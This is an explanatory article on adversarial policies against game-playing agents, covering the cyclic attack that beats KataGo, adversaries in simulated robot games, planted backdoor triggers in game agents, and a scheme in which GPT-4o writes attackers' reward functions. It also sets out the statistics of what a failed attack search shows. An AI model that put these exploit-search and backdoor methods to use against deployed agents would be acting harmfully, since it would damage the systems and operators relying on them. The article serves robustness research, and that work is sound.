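# What a Failed Search for an Adversarial Policy Shows: Black-Box, Gray-Box and Transfer Attacks on Game-Playing Agents

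## Adversarial policies, game-playing engines and levels of access

An adversarial policy is a game-playing program that researchers train to beat one opponent by exploiting that opponent's errors. It may play badly against everyone else. The opponent, called the victim, stays fixed while the adversary learns. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and reward, a "policy" is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The best-known adversarial policies play Go, a board game in which programs have been stronger than any human for about a decade.

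In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary that won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go engine. They then played the same adversary, unchanged, against Leela Zero, another engine that plays above human level, and it won 8 of 132 games, or about 6%. Leela Zero may mostly lack the flaw that the adversary exploits in KataGo, or it may have the flaw but have lost few games because the attack was designed for a different engine. To tell which, one has to know how the attacker searched and how much of the victim the attacker could see, as well as the win rate.

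### The setting

The attacker controls one of the two players in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) set out the threat model (what an attacker wants and may do) that the later work on Go follows. Earlier attacks on neural networks altered the input directly, for instance by adding faint noise to an image. In this threat model, the adversary can only take the actions open to a player. Similarly, a pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records by stepping off the kerb, but cannot edit the pixels or make a building vanish. In Go, the adversary can only place a stone or pass.

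The fixed victim makes the attacker's problem much simpler. Let T(s, a, b) give the next state of the game when the adversary does a and the victim does b in state s. The victim draws b from a policy π(b | s) that never changes, so the attacker can fold it into the rules:

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from π(b | s)

The rewards work the same way. The victim is now part of the environment, so the attacker faces a one-player problem and can use standard reinforcement learning. An attacker who knows the rules of the game perfectly may still not know T′, because that requires knowing π.

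The optimal solution to the one-player problem is the best response, a policy that no other policy outperforms against this victim. The victim's exploitability is how much more a best response earns against it than the same side would earn if both sides played perfectly. An adversary that falls short of the best response still gives a lower bound on exploitability.

Gleave and colleagues defend the frozen victim as realistic, since developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then stop changing it. Freezing the victim also helps the attacker, who gets any number of attempts at a target that never adapts. Wang and colleagues add that a Go engine must have weaknesses, because perfect play in so large a game is computationally infeasible. The engine will have encountered most of the easily found weaknesses during its own training, so those that remain tend to be hard to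 find.

### Beating the champion and losing to amateurs

A program that beats KataGo most of the time might simply be a better Go program, and Wang and colleagues say they would hesitate to call that an attack. They looked for non-transitivity, as in rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If general strength decided every game, players would fall into a single ranking and no such loop could occur. Some theorists had argued that real games approach this condition as skill rises, so a loop involving a superhuman engine should be rare.

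The results form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. A Go novice on the research team won games against it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The team also let the public play it for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and earned a rank of around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. The test was slightly unfair to the adversary, because it still predicted its human opponents' replies as if they were KataGo. The team doubts that a better model of humans would have changed much.

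A 17-kyu player who beats a superhuman engine has found a specific weakness in it. The same reasoning applies to the adversary's eight wins in 132 games (6%) against Leela Zero. That rate is low compared with its result against KataGo, but an ordinary 17-kyu player would expect to win none of those games.

Gleave and colleagues had found the same kind of loop among simulated robots. In a game called You Shall Not Pass, one humanoid runs for a finish line and another tries to block it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of episodes. The adversarial blocker won 86% while lying on the ground in contorted positions. When the researchers blinded the runner to its opponent's position, the ordinary blocker's win rate rose to 78%, but the blinded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time. The adversary had been winning by affecting what the runner saw, with hardly any blocking.

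### How an AlphaZero-style engine works

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all follow DeepMind's AlphaZero recipe, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The recipe is built around a neural network that takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. People often speak of a "policy network" and a "value network", but in these engines they are two outputs of one network.

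The engine could just play the move with the highest probability. It plays far better if it reads ahead, and it does this by Monte-Carlo tree search. The search grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position, one position at a time. In each round it walks down the tree from the top, picking a move at every step, until it arrives at a position that the tree does not yet contain. It adds that position, runs the network on it, and updates the averages along the path it took. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule by which KataGo picks each step. It takes the move c with the highest score, where

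score(c) = V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average value estimate over all positions examined so far that follow move c. P(c) is the probability the network initially gave c, n(c) is the number of rounds that have gone through c, and N is the total number of rounds for all moves available at that point.

In an invented example, after 100 rounds, a move with V = 0.6, P = 0.5 and 60 rounds behind it scores about 0.69. Another with V = 0.5, P = 0.4 and only 10 rounds scores 0.90, so the search looks at that move next, although its average is lower. If the network gave an untried move a probability of one in a thousand, the second term is about 0.01, and the search may ignore the move for a long time. When the rounds run out, the engine chooses among the moves at the top of the tree according to how much of the search went through each.

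At the opponent's turns, the search uses the same network with the signs reversed, so it effectively assumes that the opponent evaluates positions exactly as the engine does. This assumption is sensible when the engine plays against a copy of itself.

An engine's visit count is the number of positions its search examines before each move. At one visit, the engine plays directly from its network's output. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is as strong as a weak professional at one visit, passes the best humans at roughly 128, and is far stronger than them at 4,096, the setting used for the 97.3% result. They based these estimates on a chain of results between engines, which assumes that strength is transitive, at least among ordinary players.

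Search corrects many of the network's mistakes, because the consequences of a bad move usually appear a few moves later. It helps much less when the network makes the same mistake at every position along the way. The search is then averaging evaluations that share the same error, so all its averages are wrong until it gets deep enough to reach positions where the damage has already happened.

Training starts from random play. The engine plays both sides of a great many games, searching before every move, and then adjusts its network to reduce

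(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the final result, v is the network's estimate of it, p is the network's set of move probabilities, and π is the proportion of the search that went to each move (not the victim's policy, for which the letter stood earlier). So the network learns to predict who won, and to guess at once what the search took many visits to work out. Since the search plays better than the bare network, imitating it makes the network better, which in turn improves the next search. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview with KataGo's creator, describes this loop in plain terms.

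KataGo also adds random noise to the move probabilities at the root of the search tree so that the search tries unexpected moves. But the network still learns almost entirely from games against itself, where a shape that neither side has reason to build hardly ever comes up.

Wu released KataGo in 2019 as open-source software. Its main training run at the time took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors (GPUs), about a fiftieth of the computation used to train ELF OpenGo, and volunteers have since trained it for far longer. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of DeepMind's method, trained on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks. An early version won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. Leela Zero is also based on DeepMind's method, but it had no company backing. According to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020), a community of contributors donated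 the GPU time.

### Rings of stones

In Go, two players, black and white, take turns placing a stone on one of the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move. The empty points directly next to a stone are its liberties, and stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group and share their liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group is removed from the board. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can never fill both. At the end, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, so losing one big group can reverse a game.

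The adversary that beat KataGo uses what Go players now call the cyclic attack. In a typical game analysed by Wang and colleagues, KataGo plays black. The adversary opens badly, and before move 10 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90%, as a strong human in its position might. At move 20 the adversary begins a small, squarish group in one quarter of the board. The group looks dead, meaning that its eventual capture seems inevitable. Elsewhere the adversary stays near the edges and concedes the centre. It leads KataGo into building a chain of stones around the dead-looking group until the chain closes into a loop.

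From move 74, the adversary takes more than a hundred moves to surround this ring from the outside, so that its stones are both inside and around the ring. Until move 189, KataGo could still save the ring with a simple move that a person with a few months' experience might find. KataGo plays something else, loses the ring, and cannot recover. In games like this, its estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses very late, often one move before the capture.

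Wu offers a hypothesis for why a superhuman engine would miss this, in a forum post that luigi quotes in *Ars Technica article about go*. He suggests that, to judge whether a group is safe, the network learns to do something like walking along the group in every direction from any starting point, adding up liberties and eyes until the group ends. This gives the right total if the group branches like a tree, because every walk ends. On a large ring, the walk keeps going round and counts the same liberties two, three or four times, so a group about to be captured appears very safe. Tiny rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble. Wu estimates that this shortcut works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games, so training puts little pressure on the network to replace it.

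The design of KataGo's network makes such a shortcut plausible. The network is mainly convolutional. Each convolutional layer computes its result for a point on the board from nearby points in the previous layer, so information crosses the board in small steps. KataGo also has some layers that take averages and maxima over the whole board, but an average does not show whether a chain of stones closes on itself.

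Wang and colleagues have evidence that the error depends on the ring itself. They took positions containing a ring and swapped the colour of a stone or two, which broke the ring but left the score, the safety of the groups and the best next moves almost unchanged. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the paired boards very differently, and the difference showed up strongly in a few channels at one layer of the network. These results do not establish that double counting is the mechanism.

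A later experiment counts against part of the hypothesis. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) built a professional-level Go engine around a vision transformer, a type of network that processes the whole board at once, and cyclic attacks beat it too. They conclude that convolution is not the cause. They suspect self-play, because an engine that only plays copies of itself may settle on a flawed way of judging groups that neither copy exploits. The result is hard to explain by local layers alone, but it is consistent with Wu's point about rarity, since the transformer also learned from self-play, where large rings were presumably just as rare. Wu is more cautious in the Go Magic interview, where he says that people are not entirely sure why networks make this mistake. He also mentions another rule of thumb, for telling real eyes from false ones, that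 fails on groups that loop.

### What the attacker can see

Attackers differ in how much they can learn about the victim's policy, and the usual terms for this are black-box, gray-box and white-box access.

An attacker with black-box access sees only what happens in play. Gleave and colleagues gave their adversaries this kind of access. The adversaries could play the robot victims any number of times and observe their behavior, but had no access to their weights or internal activations (the numbers a network computes before its output). If a certain posture would make the runner fall over, an adversary could discover this only by happening to adopt it during an episode.

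An attacker with gray-box access can run the victim's network on any input but cannot read its weights or compute gradients, which show how a small change to an input or a weight would alter the output. Wang and colleagues had this kind of access to KataGo. Throughout its tree search, their adversary queried KataGo's network to find which replies it favoured, even in positions that had never occurred in any game. Anyone who can run a copy of an engine has at least this much access. KataGo's weights are public, so the researchers imposed the limit on themselves. It meant they could not start the adversary from KataGo's weights and had to begin with a randomly initialised network.

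An attacker with white-box access can see inside the victim's network. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of attack in a simulated football game in which each agent controls a team of eleven. At every timestep, a black-box control adversary received only the state of the pitch, while three other versions also received data from the victim's network. One got the victim's action probabilities and its estimate of how well it was doing, another got the activations of the network's final layer, and the third got all of these. The researchers trained each adversary for 50 million timesteps and repeated the comparison over 20 victims. All three informed versions outperformed the control, and the two that received activations did as well after 5 million timesteps as the control did after 50 million.

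If that experiment had stopped at 5 million timesteps, it would have shown a strong attack and a much weaker one against the same victims. Casper and colleagues call all three informed versions white-box, but action probabilities and value estimates are outputs of the network, so an attacker with gray-box access could obtain them too. The version that used only these outputs also beat the control, so part of the advantage did not require access to the network's internals.

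Zero-shot transfer means training an attack against one victim and then using it on another without further training, as Wang and colleagues did when they attacked Leela Zero. The attacker may never have trained against the new victim or run its network.

An attacker's access to the victim can differ between training and play. Someone who downloads an engine can train an adversary against that copy and then play the original on a public server. If the adversary needs nothing from the victim during play, limits on what the server reveals will not stop it. By contrast, the football adversaries need the victim's internal numbers at every timestep of the match, which are available to a developer testing its own system but usually not to an outsider.

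| Attack | Access while training | Access while playing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots (Gleave and colleagues) | Black-box | Sees the victim's body and movements |
| Football, activation-reading versions (Casper and colleagues) | White-box | White-box, at every timestep |
| Go, against KataGo (Wang and colleagues) | Gray-box | Gray-box: runs KataGo's network to predict replies |
| Go, same adversary against Leela Zero (Wang and colleagues) | Gray-box to KataGo, none to Leela Zero | Sees Leela Zero's moves, still runs KataGo's network |

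The adversary therefore had two handicaps against Leela Zero. It had never trained against that engine, and before every move it searched ahead as if its opponent were KataGo.

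## What a failed search implies in logic and statistics

A win rate, such as the 6% against Leela Zero, measures one adversary. Exploitability depends on the best adversary there could be.

### From win rate to exploitability

Let u(α, π) be the average payoff to an adversary α against the victim π, and let v* be its side's payoff under perfect play, known as the game's minimax value. The victim's exploitability is then

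E(π) = max over all α of u(α, π) − v*

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) uses the same definition for games with hidden information and adds that the result is never negative, because one of the policies open to the adversary is perfect play, which earns at least v* against any opponent.

In Go, count a win as 1 and a loss as 0. White receives compensation for moving second, usually with an extra half point, so draws do not occur. Under perfect play the same colour would win every time, so two perfect players who swap colours would each win half their games. That makes v* equal to 1/2, and exploitability lies between 0 and 1/2. Any adversary α̂ that comes out of training is just one of the policies in the maximum, so

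E(π) ≥ u(α̂, π) − 1/2

If the adversary played both colours equally often, its 97.3% win rate against KataGo means that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.473, close to the maximum. Its 6% win rate against Leela Zero gives a lower bound of −0.44, which is uninformative because exploitability cannot be negative. The same is true for any adversary that loses more than half its games.

Only some papers treat these figures as lower bounds. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a paper on training thousands of agents together, explicitly calls them lower bounds because a poorly trained attacker understates what a better one could gain. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a trained attacker's success rate as its estimate of the victim's exploitability and takes a lower rate as a sign of a more robust victim, though a lower rate could also mean that the attacker learned badly.

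Exploitability can also fail to distinguish strong programs from weak ones in a game like Go. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, because a best response beats either of them. The DeepMind-led team suggests measuring how much training an attacker needs before it wins. This is more useful for a Go engine, which certainly makes mistakes. Its exploitability is almost certain to be high, but a search can provide evidence of how hard those mistakes are to find.

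The formula also does not account for how weak the adversary is at ordinary Go. Even if a typical 17-kyu player could beat Leela Zero once in a thousand games, the chance of eight or more wins in 132 would be less than two in a trillion, yet those wins make no difference to the bound. Tseng and colleagues likewise ruled out general skill as the explanation when the original cyclic adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of its games against their transformer engine. A few wins by a very weak player can reveal a flaw, but they don't show how often an attacker trained to exploit it could succeed.

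### Zero wins in n games

Suppose that an adversary plays n games and wins none. If its true win rate is w and the games are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − w)ⁿ. The higher w is, the less likely a blank score becomes, so we can rule out every w for which the chance is below 5%. The largest value left is the solution of (1 − w)ⁿ = 0.05, which is

w = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation comes from taking logarithms, since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − w) is close to −w when w is small. Statisticians call it the rule of three. Drug companies use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial suffered, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this as a regulatory requirement.

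| Games, all lost | 95% upper limit on win rate | Rule of three | Upper end of a two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 0.75% | 0.92% |

The last column is included because the charts in the Go papers show two-sided intervals, which leave 2.5% at each end. With these intervals, the upper limit after zero wins in n games is about 3.7/n.

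The same calculation works for a perfect record. Wang and colleagues point out that ELF OpenGo's 20 straight wins against professionals establish only that its win rate is above about 83%.

The limit holds only if the games are independent. If neither player's choices involve any randomness, every game with the same colours is a repeat, and 400 losses provide only as much evidence as two. The limit also applies only to the adversary that played, against that victim, at those visit counts.

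Medical reviewers face this problem too. When a trial reports no cases of a side effect, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thorough their detection methods were. The rule of three accounts for the number of patients, but not for side effects that doctors missed because they did not look for them.

### The best adversary found and the best that exists

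Write w* for the best response's win rate, w(α̂) for the true win rate of the best adversary that the search found, and ŵ for the share of test games that this adversary won. Then

w* − ŵ = [w* − w(α̂)] + [w(α̂) − ŵ]

The right bracket is the sampling gap, which shrinks towards zero as more test games are played. The left bracket is the search gap, which can be almost as large as 1 and doesn't change with the number of test games. For example, an earlier adversary from Wang and colleagues lost all 1,600 games against a patched KataGo, which caps its win rate at about 0.2%. A new search then produced an adversary that won all 1,048 of its games.

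Even a search that finds a winning adversary may not find the strongest one. Researchers examined 50 games between the cyclic adversary and KataGo at a million visits per move. The adversary lost nine, and a Go expert found that in five of those it had trapped the ring and reached a winning position, then let KataGo escape. It had been predicting KataGo's replies from the network alone, without search. When the researchers made it simulate enough of KataGo's search, it found a correct move in all five positions. Its 82% win rate in those games therefore understates what even this one strategy can do.

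A search can also fail because an attacker that loses every game receives the same reward whatever it does, and so has little to learn from. Timbers and colleagues suspect that this happened when they attacked their own chess program. Their method exploited a version of the program from early in its training but none of the later versions they tried. Yet the finished program could not beat Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, at any setting above level 5. The search therefore failed even though there were opponents the program could not beat.

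### How much a failure should change one's mind

Let q be the probability, before the search, that some adversary within the attacker's means can reach the stated win rate. Let d be the detection power of the search, meaning the probability that it finds such an adversary if one exists. If none exists, the search is bound to fail. Bayes' rule then gives

P(exploit exists, given that the search failed) = q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)]

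It is simpler in terms of odds. A failed search multiplies the odds that an exploit exists by 1 − d.

Suppose, for illustration, that q = 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If one team's search has a power of 0.3, the odds after it fails are 9 × 0.7 = 6.3 to 1, a probability of 0.86. If another team's search has a power of 0.95, the odds after it fails are 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 to 1, a probability of 0.31. Both teams would report that they found no exploit, but the first has learned very little, and the second should still think there is nearly a one-in-three chance that it missed one.

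The condition "within the attacker's means" is essential. No Go engine plays perfectly, so without this condition q is practically 1 for any engine, and a failed search cannot lower a probability of 1.

The 0.9 figure may not be too pessimistic. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) argues that we should assume by default that any new defence does not work. It studies image classifiers, where stronger attacks later broke most published defences. The record in Go is shorter but similar. Tseng and colleagues tried three defences and trained new adversaries that beat all three.

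Repeating a search can make up for low power if the runs are independent. Nine independent searches with a power of 0.3 each have a combined power of 0.96. However, searches with the same design tend to fail for the same reasons. Suppose, again for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that an existing exploit is of a type the design can never find, and that each run finds any other type with probability 0.6. A single run still has a power of 0.3. After nine failures, though, the probability that an exploit exists is 0.82, and it would still be 0.82 after a thousand more.

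### Estimating detection power

The most direct way to estimate a search's power is to run it on a victim that is known to have a flaw. Laboratory scientists call this a positive control. Zimmermann and colleagues built one for attacks that try to change an image classifier's answer by altering the image slightly. They keep all of the defended network except its last layer and train a new last layer for each test image. The new layer has to put the image and very slightly altered copies of it in one class, and copies altered by the full amount the rules allow in another. A permitted alteration that changes the answer therefore always exists, and a good attack should find it.

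They ran this test on the attacks that researchers originally used to evaluate 13 published defences, and required a 95% success rate. Eleven of the 13 attacks failed. One of these found the planted flaw only 4% of the time, because a bug let part of the network change during the attack. After they fixed the bug and lengthened the attack, the classifier's accuracy under attack fell from the published 60% to 1% or less.

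In a positive control, random guessing will find a planted flaw that is too easy, so the team also runs a random attack for comparison. If the flaw is too hard, a good attack may miss it. Two of the 13 evaluations passed the test although they were faulty. In one, the planted flaw was too easy, and in the other, the attack worked but its users had aimed it at the wrong labels. A search that fails the control therefore has low power, but passing shows power only on flaws that resemble the planted one.

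Researchers can also plant flaws in game-playing agents. *BACKDOORL* (2021) trains one policy to lose quickly, then trains the victim to imitate that policy after its opponent makes a particular series of moves and to imitate a good player otherwise. The trigger lowered the victim's win rate by 17% to 37%. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) looks for such triggers in agents that someone may have tampered with. Another option is to use a victim whose exploitability is already known. Timbers and colleagues checked their method this way on simple poker strategies, and it recovered between 69% and 100% of the true exploitability.

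In Go, the 2022 version of KataGo already has a well-documented flaw, so researchers don't need to plant one. A new search method that finds no exploit in that version has low power. But this control is too easy for a search that starts from the published cyclic adversary. Such a search will pass immediately, even if it is bad at finding new exploits.

Tseng and colleagues ran a nine-round arms race. In each round they retrained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. In three rounds the adversary ended with a fairly poor win rate. The final adversary later beat all the earlier victims, so the researchers concluded that those three adversaries had got stuck and that their victims were no more robust than the others. This suggests that searches starting from the previous round's adversary have a power of very roughly two-thirds.

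When every run fails, repetition is less informative. Timbers and colleagues got similar results in three separate runs of their chess attack, which makes bad luck an unlikely explanation, but the lack of a learning signal could still explain the failure. It is better to vary the method as well. *Mean-Field Diffuser* trains attackers with two different learning algorithms, adds a third attacker that looks one step ahead, and keeps whichever does best.

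It also helps to see how success changes with effort. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends plotting an attack's success rate against the size of the changes it may make to the input. If allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate, something is probably wrong with the attack. For adversarial policies, it is natural to plot success against computation, which the Go papers measure in GPU-days (a day of work by one V100 graphics processor).

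The cyclic adversary's training shows how misleading a single point on such a curve can be. After roughly 160 GPU-days, it consistently beat KataGo without search but won almost no games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues report that it won 65% of games at 4,096 visits after 750 GPU-days and 94% after about 1,200. Anyone who had stopped at 160 GPU-days and looked only at the stronger setting would have recorded a failure, even though the wins against the weaker setting showed that the search was making progress.

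A win rate that levels off during training is more discouraging, but it is still the result of one training run. One adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained against the final victim of their arms race won 81% of games at 512 visits, but its win rate at 4,096 visits levelled off at 4% after about 1,400 GPU-days. The final adversary from the arms race, however, won 59% of games against the same victim at 4,096 visits.

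### Robustness as the cost of an attack

If every engine has some exploit, it makes little sense to define a robust engine as one that has none. Tseng and colleagues offer three definitions that avoid this. The one closest to the question of failed searches is training-compute robustness, the least computation that is enough to train a winning adversary. For a victim π and a tolerance p, it is

R_p(π) = min of C(τ) over all training schemes τ whose adversary beats π in at least a fraction 1 − p of games

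Here C(τ) is the computation that training scheme τ uses. The adversary is not allowed to use more computation per move than the victim. The schemes include different attack algorithms and different settings of the same algorithm.

Each successful attack sets an upper bound on this minimum. The cyclic adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days to train and beat KataGo 97% of the time, so KataGo's robustness at p = 0.03 is at most 2,200 GPU-days, or about 10% of the compute used to train KataGo. An attack that succeeded with less compute would lower the bound.

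A failed attack gives no lower bound on R, the minimum compute needed for a successful attack across all schemes. If a team uses 5,000 GPU-days on one scheme without success, it has learned only that this scheme does not work with that much compute. A scheme that nobody has tried might work with 50. To show that R is above 5,000, the team would have to show that every other scheme also fails with that much compute.

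Robustness also has an upper bound that can be found without running an attack. A copy of the victim wins half its games against the original, so at p = 0.5 robustness cannot exceed the resources needed to train the victim. An attacker with white-box access can copy the weights without any training, which lowers the bound to zero. This is one reason the definition has to specify the attacker's access.

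The second definition, human robustness, compares the engine with people. An engine is human-robust in a given environment if an all-knowing observer could find no decisions to hand to a person of ordinary skill who, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better. One good counterexample refutes a claim of human robustness, and none of the engines the team tested met the standard. An amateur facing the cyclic attack would capture the group inside the ring. A search that finds no counterexample neither refutes nor proves the claim.

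The remaining definition, inference-compute robustness, is the rate at which a victim's win rate against an adversary rises as the victim uses more compute per move. For a set of adversaries, it is the slowest of these rates. KataGo does poorly on this measure. Its win rate against the cyclic adversary rose from about 3% at 4,096 visits to 28% at ten million. Here too, an unknown adversary could make the true robustness lower than the measured value, but never higher.

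### What a certificate would take

Certifying that no adversary can reach a given win rate requires computing the best response exactly or proving an upper bound on its win rate. Timbers and colleagues note that the time for an exact computation grows in proportion to the number of states in the game, which they put at roughly 10^170 for Go.

The largest solved games are tiny by comparison. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (Mhalla and Prost, 2013) weakly solves a small version of chess with about 9 × 10^18 legal positions, and it gives 5 × 10^20 for checkers, which others had already solved. A weak solution proves the result of perfect play from the starting position and gives each side a strategy that achieves it, while a strong solution would cover every legal position. A player that follows a weak solution has zero exploitability, so such a solution would be a true certificate.

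Researchers are still working on much smaller forms of Go. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) studies exact values under a rule that forbids repeating any earlier board position. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) studies a simplified 7-by-7 game in which White wins by making a single safe group. Many experts believe White can always do this, and the researchers are trying to prove it.

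Certifying one fixed engine is easier than solving the game, because only the adversary's choices branch, but it is still infeasible. If the adversary had just ten moves worth considering at each of 100 turns, there would be 10^100 lines of play to check, and the engine would have to search for its replies in each one.

A formal proof could in principle avoid the enumeration. Such proofs exist for some image classifiers, but they cover only small changes to a given image, whereas a Go adversary can make any legal move. The claim "No opponent can reliably beat KataGo" is also false, so it cannot be proved. The claim would have to be that no opponent can do so with little computation, which means proving that every possible training scheme needs at least a certain amount. Zimmermann and colleagues compare claims of robustness to a proof that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily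 checked answers have no fast method of solution. There too, showing that the methods people have tried do not work is not enough.

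## Black-box attackers that only play against the victim

Certifying a Go engine's robustness is infeasible, so evidence about it has to come from attacks. In the attack that needs the least access, the attacker plays the victim many times and learns from the results.

### Learning from wins and losses

An attacker can use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm against a fixed victim. Gleave and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The adversary is a neural network that assigns probabilities to its possible actions. After it plays a batch of episodes, PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest.

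The measure of "better than expected" is the advantage, A, which is the reward that followed an action minus the reward that a second network had predicted at that point. Let r be the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO adjusts the policy to increase the average of

min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" moves r to the nearer limit if it falls outside the range. When A is positive, raising r helps only until r reaches 1 + ε. Gleave and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so an update gains nothing by making an action more than 20% likelier than before, and one lucky episode cannot transform the policy.

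The adversary received a reward only at the end of each episode, positive if it won and negative if it lost or tied.

A victim with memory may act differently in two situations that look identical to the adversary. In three of the four games that Gleave and colleagues used, the victims were LSTMs, networks that carry information forward from earlier timesteps. Such a victim is still a fixed part of the environment, but the adversary cannot see its memory.

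### Four games with simulated robots

The method began with these robot experiments. Behzadan and Munir had earlier tested an adversarial car against self-driving cars, but driving is partly cooperative, and in such tasks even the best possible policy may be exploitable. Gleave and colleagues therefore used only zero-sum games.

The victims were agents that Bansal and colleagues released in 2018 after training them by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million timesteps. Each adversary trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of its victim's total. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. The researchers trained five adversaries against each victim, starting from different random points, and kept the best one.

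| Game | Victims | How the adversary wins | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 3 | As goalkeeper, if the victim fails to score | Beat the median victim more often than ordinary goalkeepers did |
| You Shall Not Pass | 1 | If the victim fails to reach the finish line | 86% of episodes, against 47% for an ordinary blocker |
| Sumo Humans | 3 | If the victim falls first | Very effective against one victim, 62% and 45% against the others |
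| Sumo Ants | 4 | If the victim, a four-legged robot, falls first | Poor |

The adversaries in the first two games never stood up. In Sumo Humans, a robot that falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of episodes. The other two victims did better against the adversary, which beat them less often than ordinary opponents did.

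The adversary's particular movements mattered, because most of these victims did not lose to just any strange opponent. The researchers tested one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move at all. These won as often as 30% to 50% of the time in Kick and Defend, but less than 1% in the other games. The researchers also recorded the victims' internal activations and fitted a statistical model to those that a normal opponent produced. Under this model, the victims' activations were least likely against the adversary and only slightly more likely against the random opponent, even though the random opponent rarely won outside Kick and Defend. The blinding test also supports the conclusion that the adversary's movements mattered, and its results in the other games followed the same trend as in You Shall Not Pass.

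The low win rate in Sumo Ants is harder to interpret, because it could come from a robust victim, a game that offers few ways to exploit anyone, or a badly tuned attacker. The researchers suggest that a victim is more vulnerable when its opponent controls more of what it observes. A humanoid's joints account for 24 of the numbers in the victim's input, and an ant's for only 15. That fits the results, but the two bodies also differ in other ways. For example, an ant is harder to topple because it has four legs. The search may also have been weaker in Sumo Ants, because the researchers tuned several of PPO's settings on Kick and Defend and Sumo Humans, then used the same settings for the ants.

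Gleave and colleagues also tried to repair the runner in You Shall Not Pass by training it further against its adversary. The adversary's win rate dropped to around 10%, but the runner could no longer deal with an ordinary blocker. Mixing ordinary blockers into the training helped, though they still won 57% of episodes, roughly ten points more than before the retraining. When the researchers repeated the attack on both retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. They lay flat and tripped the runner, whereas the first had made it fall without touching it.

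The new adversaries also beat the original runner, so tripping would already have worked against it, but the first search found a different exploit. A successful search finds one exploit, which may not be the only one or the easiest to repair.

In slides about this work, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one family of games and only victims trained by self-play. They add that the adversary's actions translated quite simply into the victim's observations, since moving a limb changes its position in the victim's input. In Go, by contrast, a stone may matter only because of what happens fifty moves later.

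### Changing the reward

Two papers from 2021 kept the basic setup but changed the adversary's training objective. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) summarises both. Xian Wu and colleagues (not the Wu who created KataGo) used an objective that amplifies differences in policy, while Guo and colleagues rewarded the adversary for its own gains and for the victim's losses. The victim's loss is not always the adversary's gain, because a game can end badly for both players, as a tie does in the robot games.

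Jiang and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, write the adversary's reward function. In each round, GPT-4o proposed four reward functions, and the researchers briefly trained an adversary on each. GPT-4o then picked the best, and the training results went into the prompt for the next round. Four rounds of this were enough. The reward function for Sumo Humans rewarded standing upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing the opponent, with more weight on aggression as the adversary improved. In a final stage, the adversary received extra reward for influencing the victim at moments when a bad action would harm the victim most.

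The team compared this method with the plain win-or-lose reward and with Guo's. Each figure is the share of episodes in which the attack succeeded.

| Task | Win-or-lose reward | Guo's reward | GPT-4o's reward | GPT-4o's reward plus final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Kick and Defend | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
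| Merging onto a motorway | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The attackers saw the victim's observations as well as their own, which is slightly more than pure black-box access. In the robot games, the extra information is mostly the speeds of the victim's joints and the forces on them.

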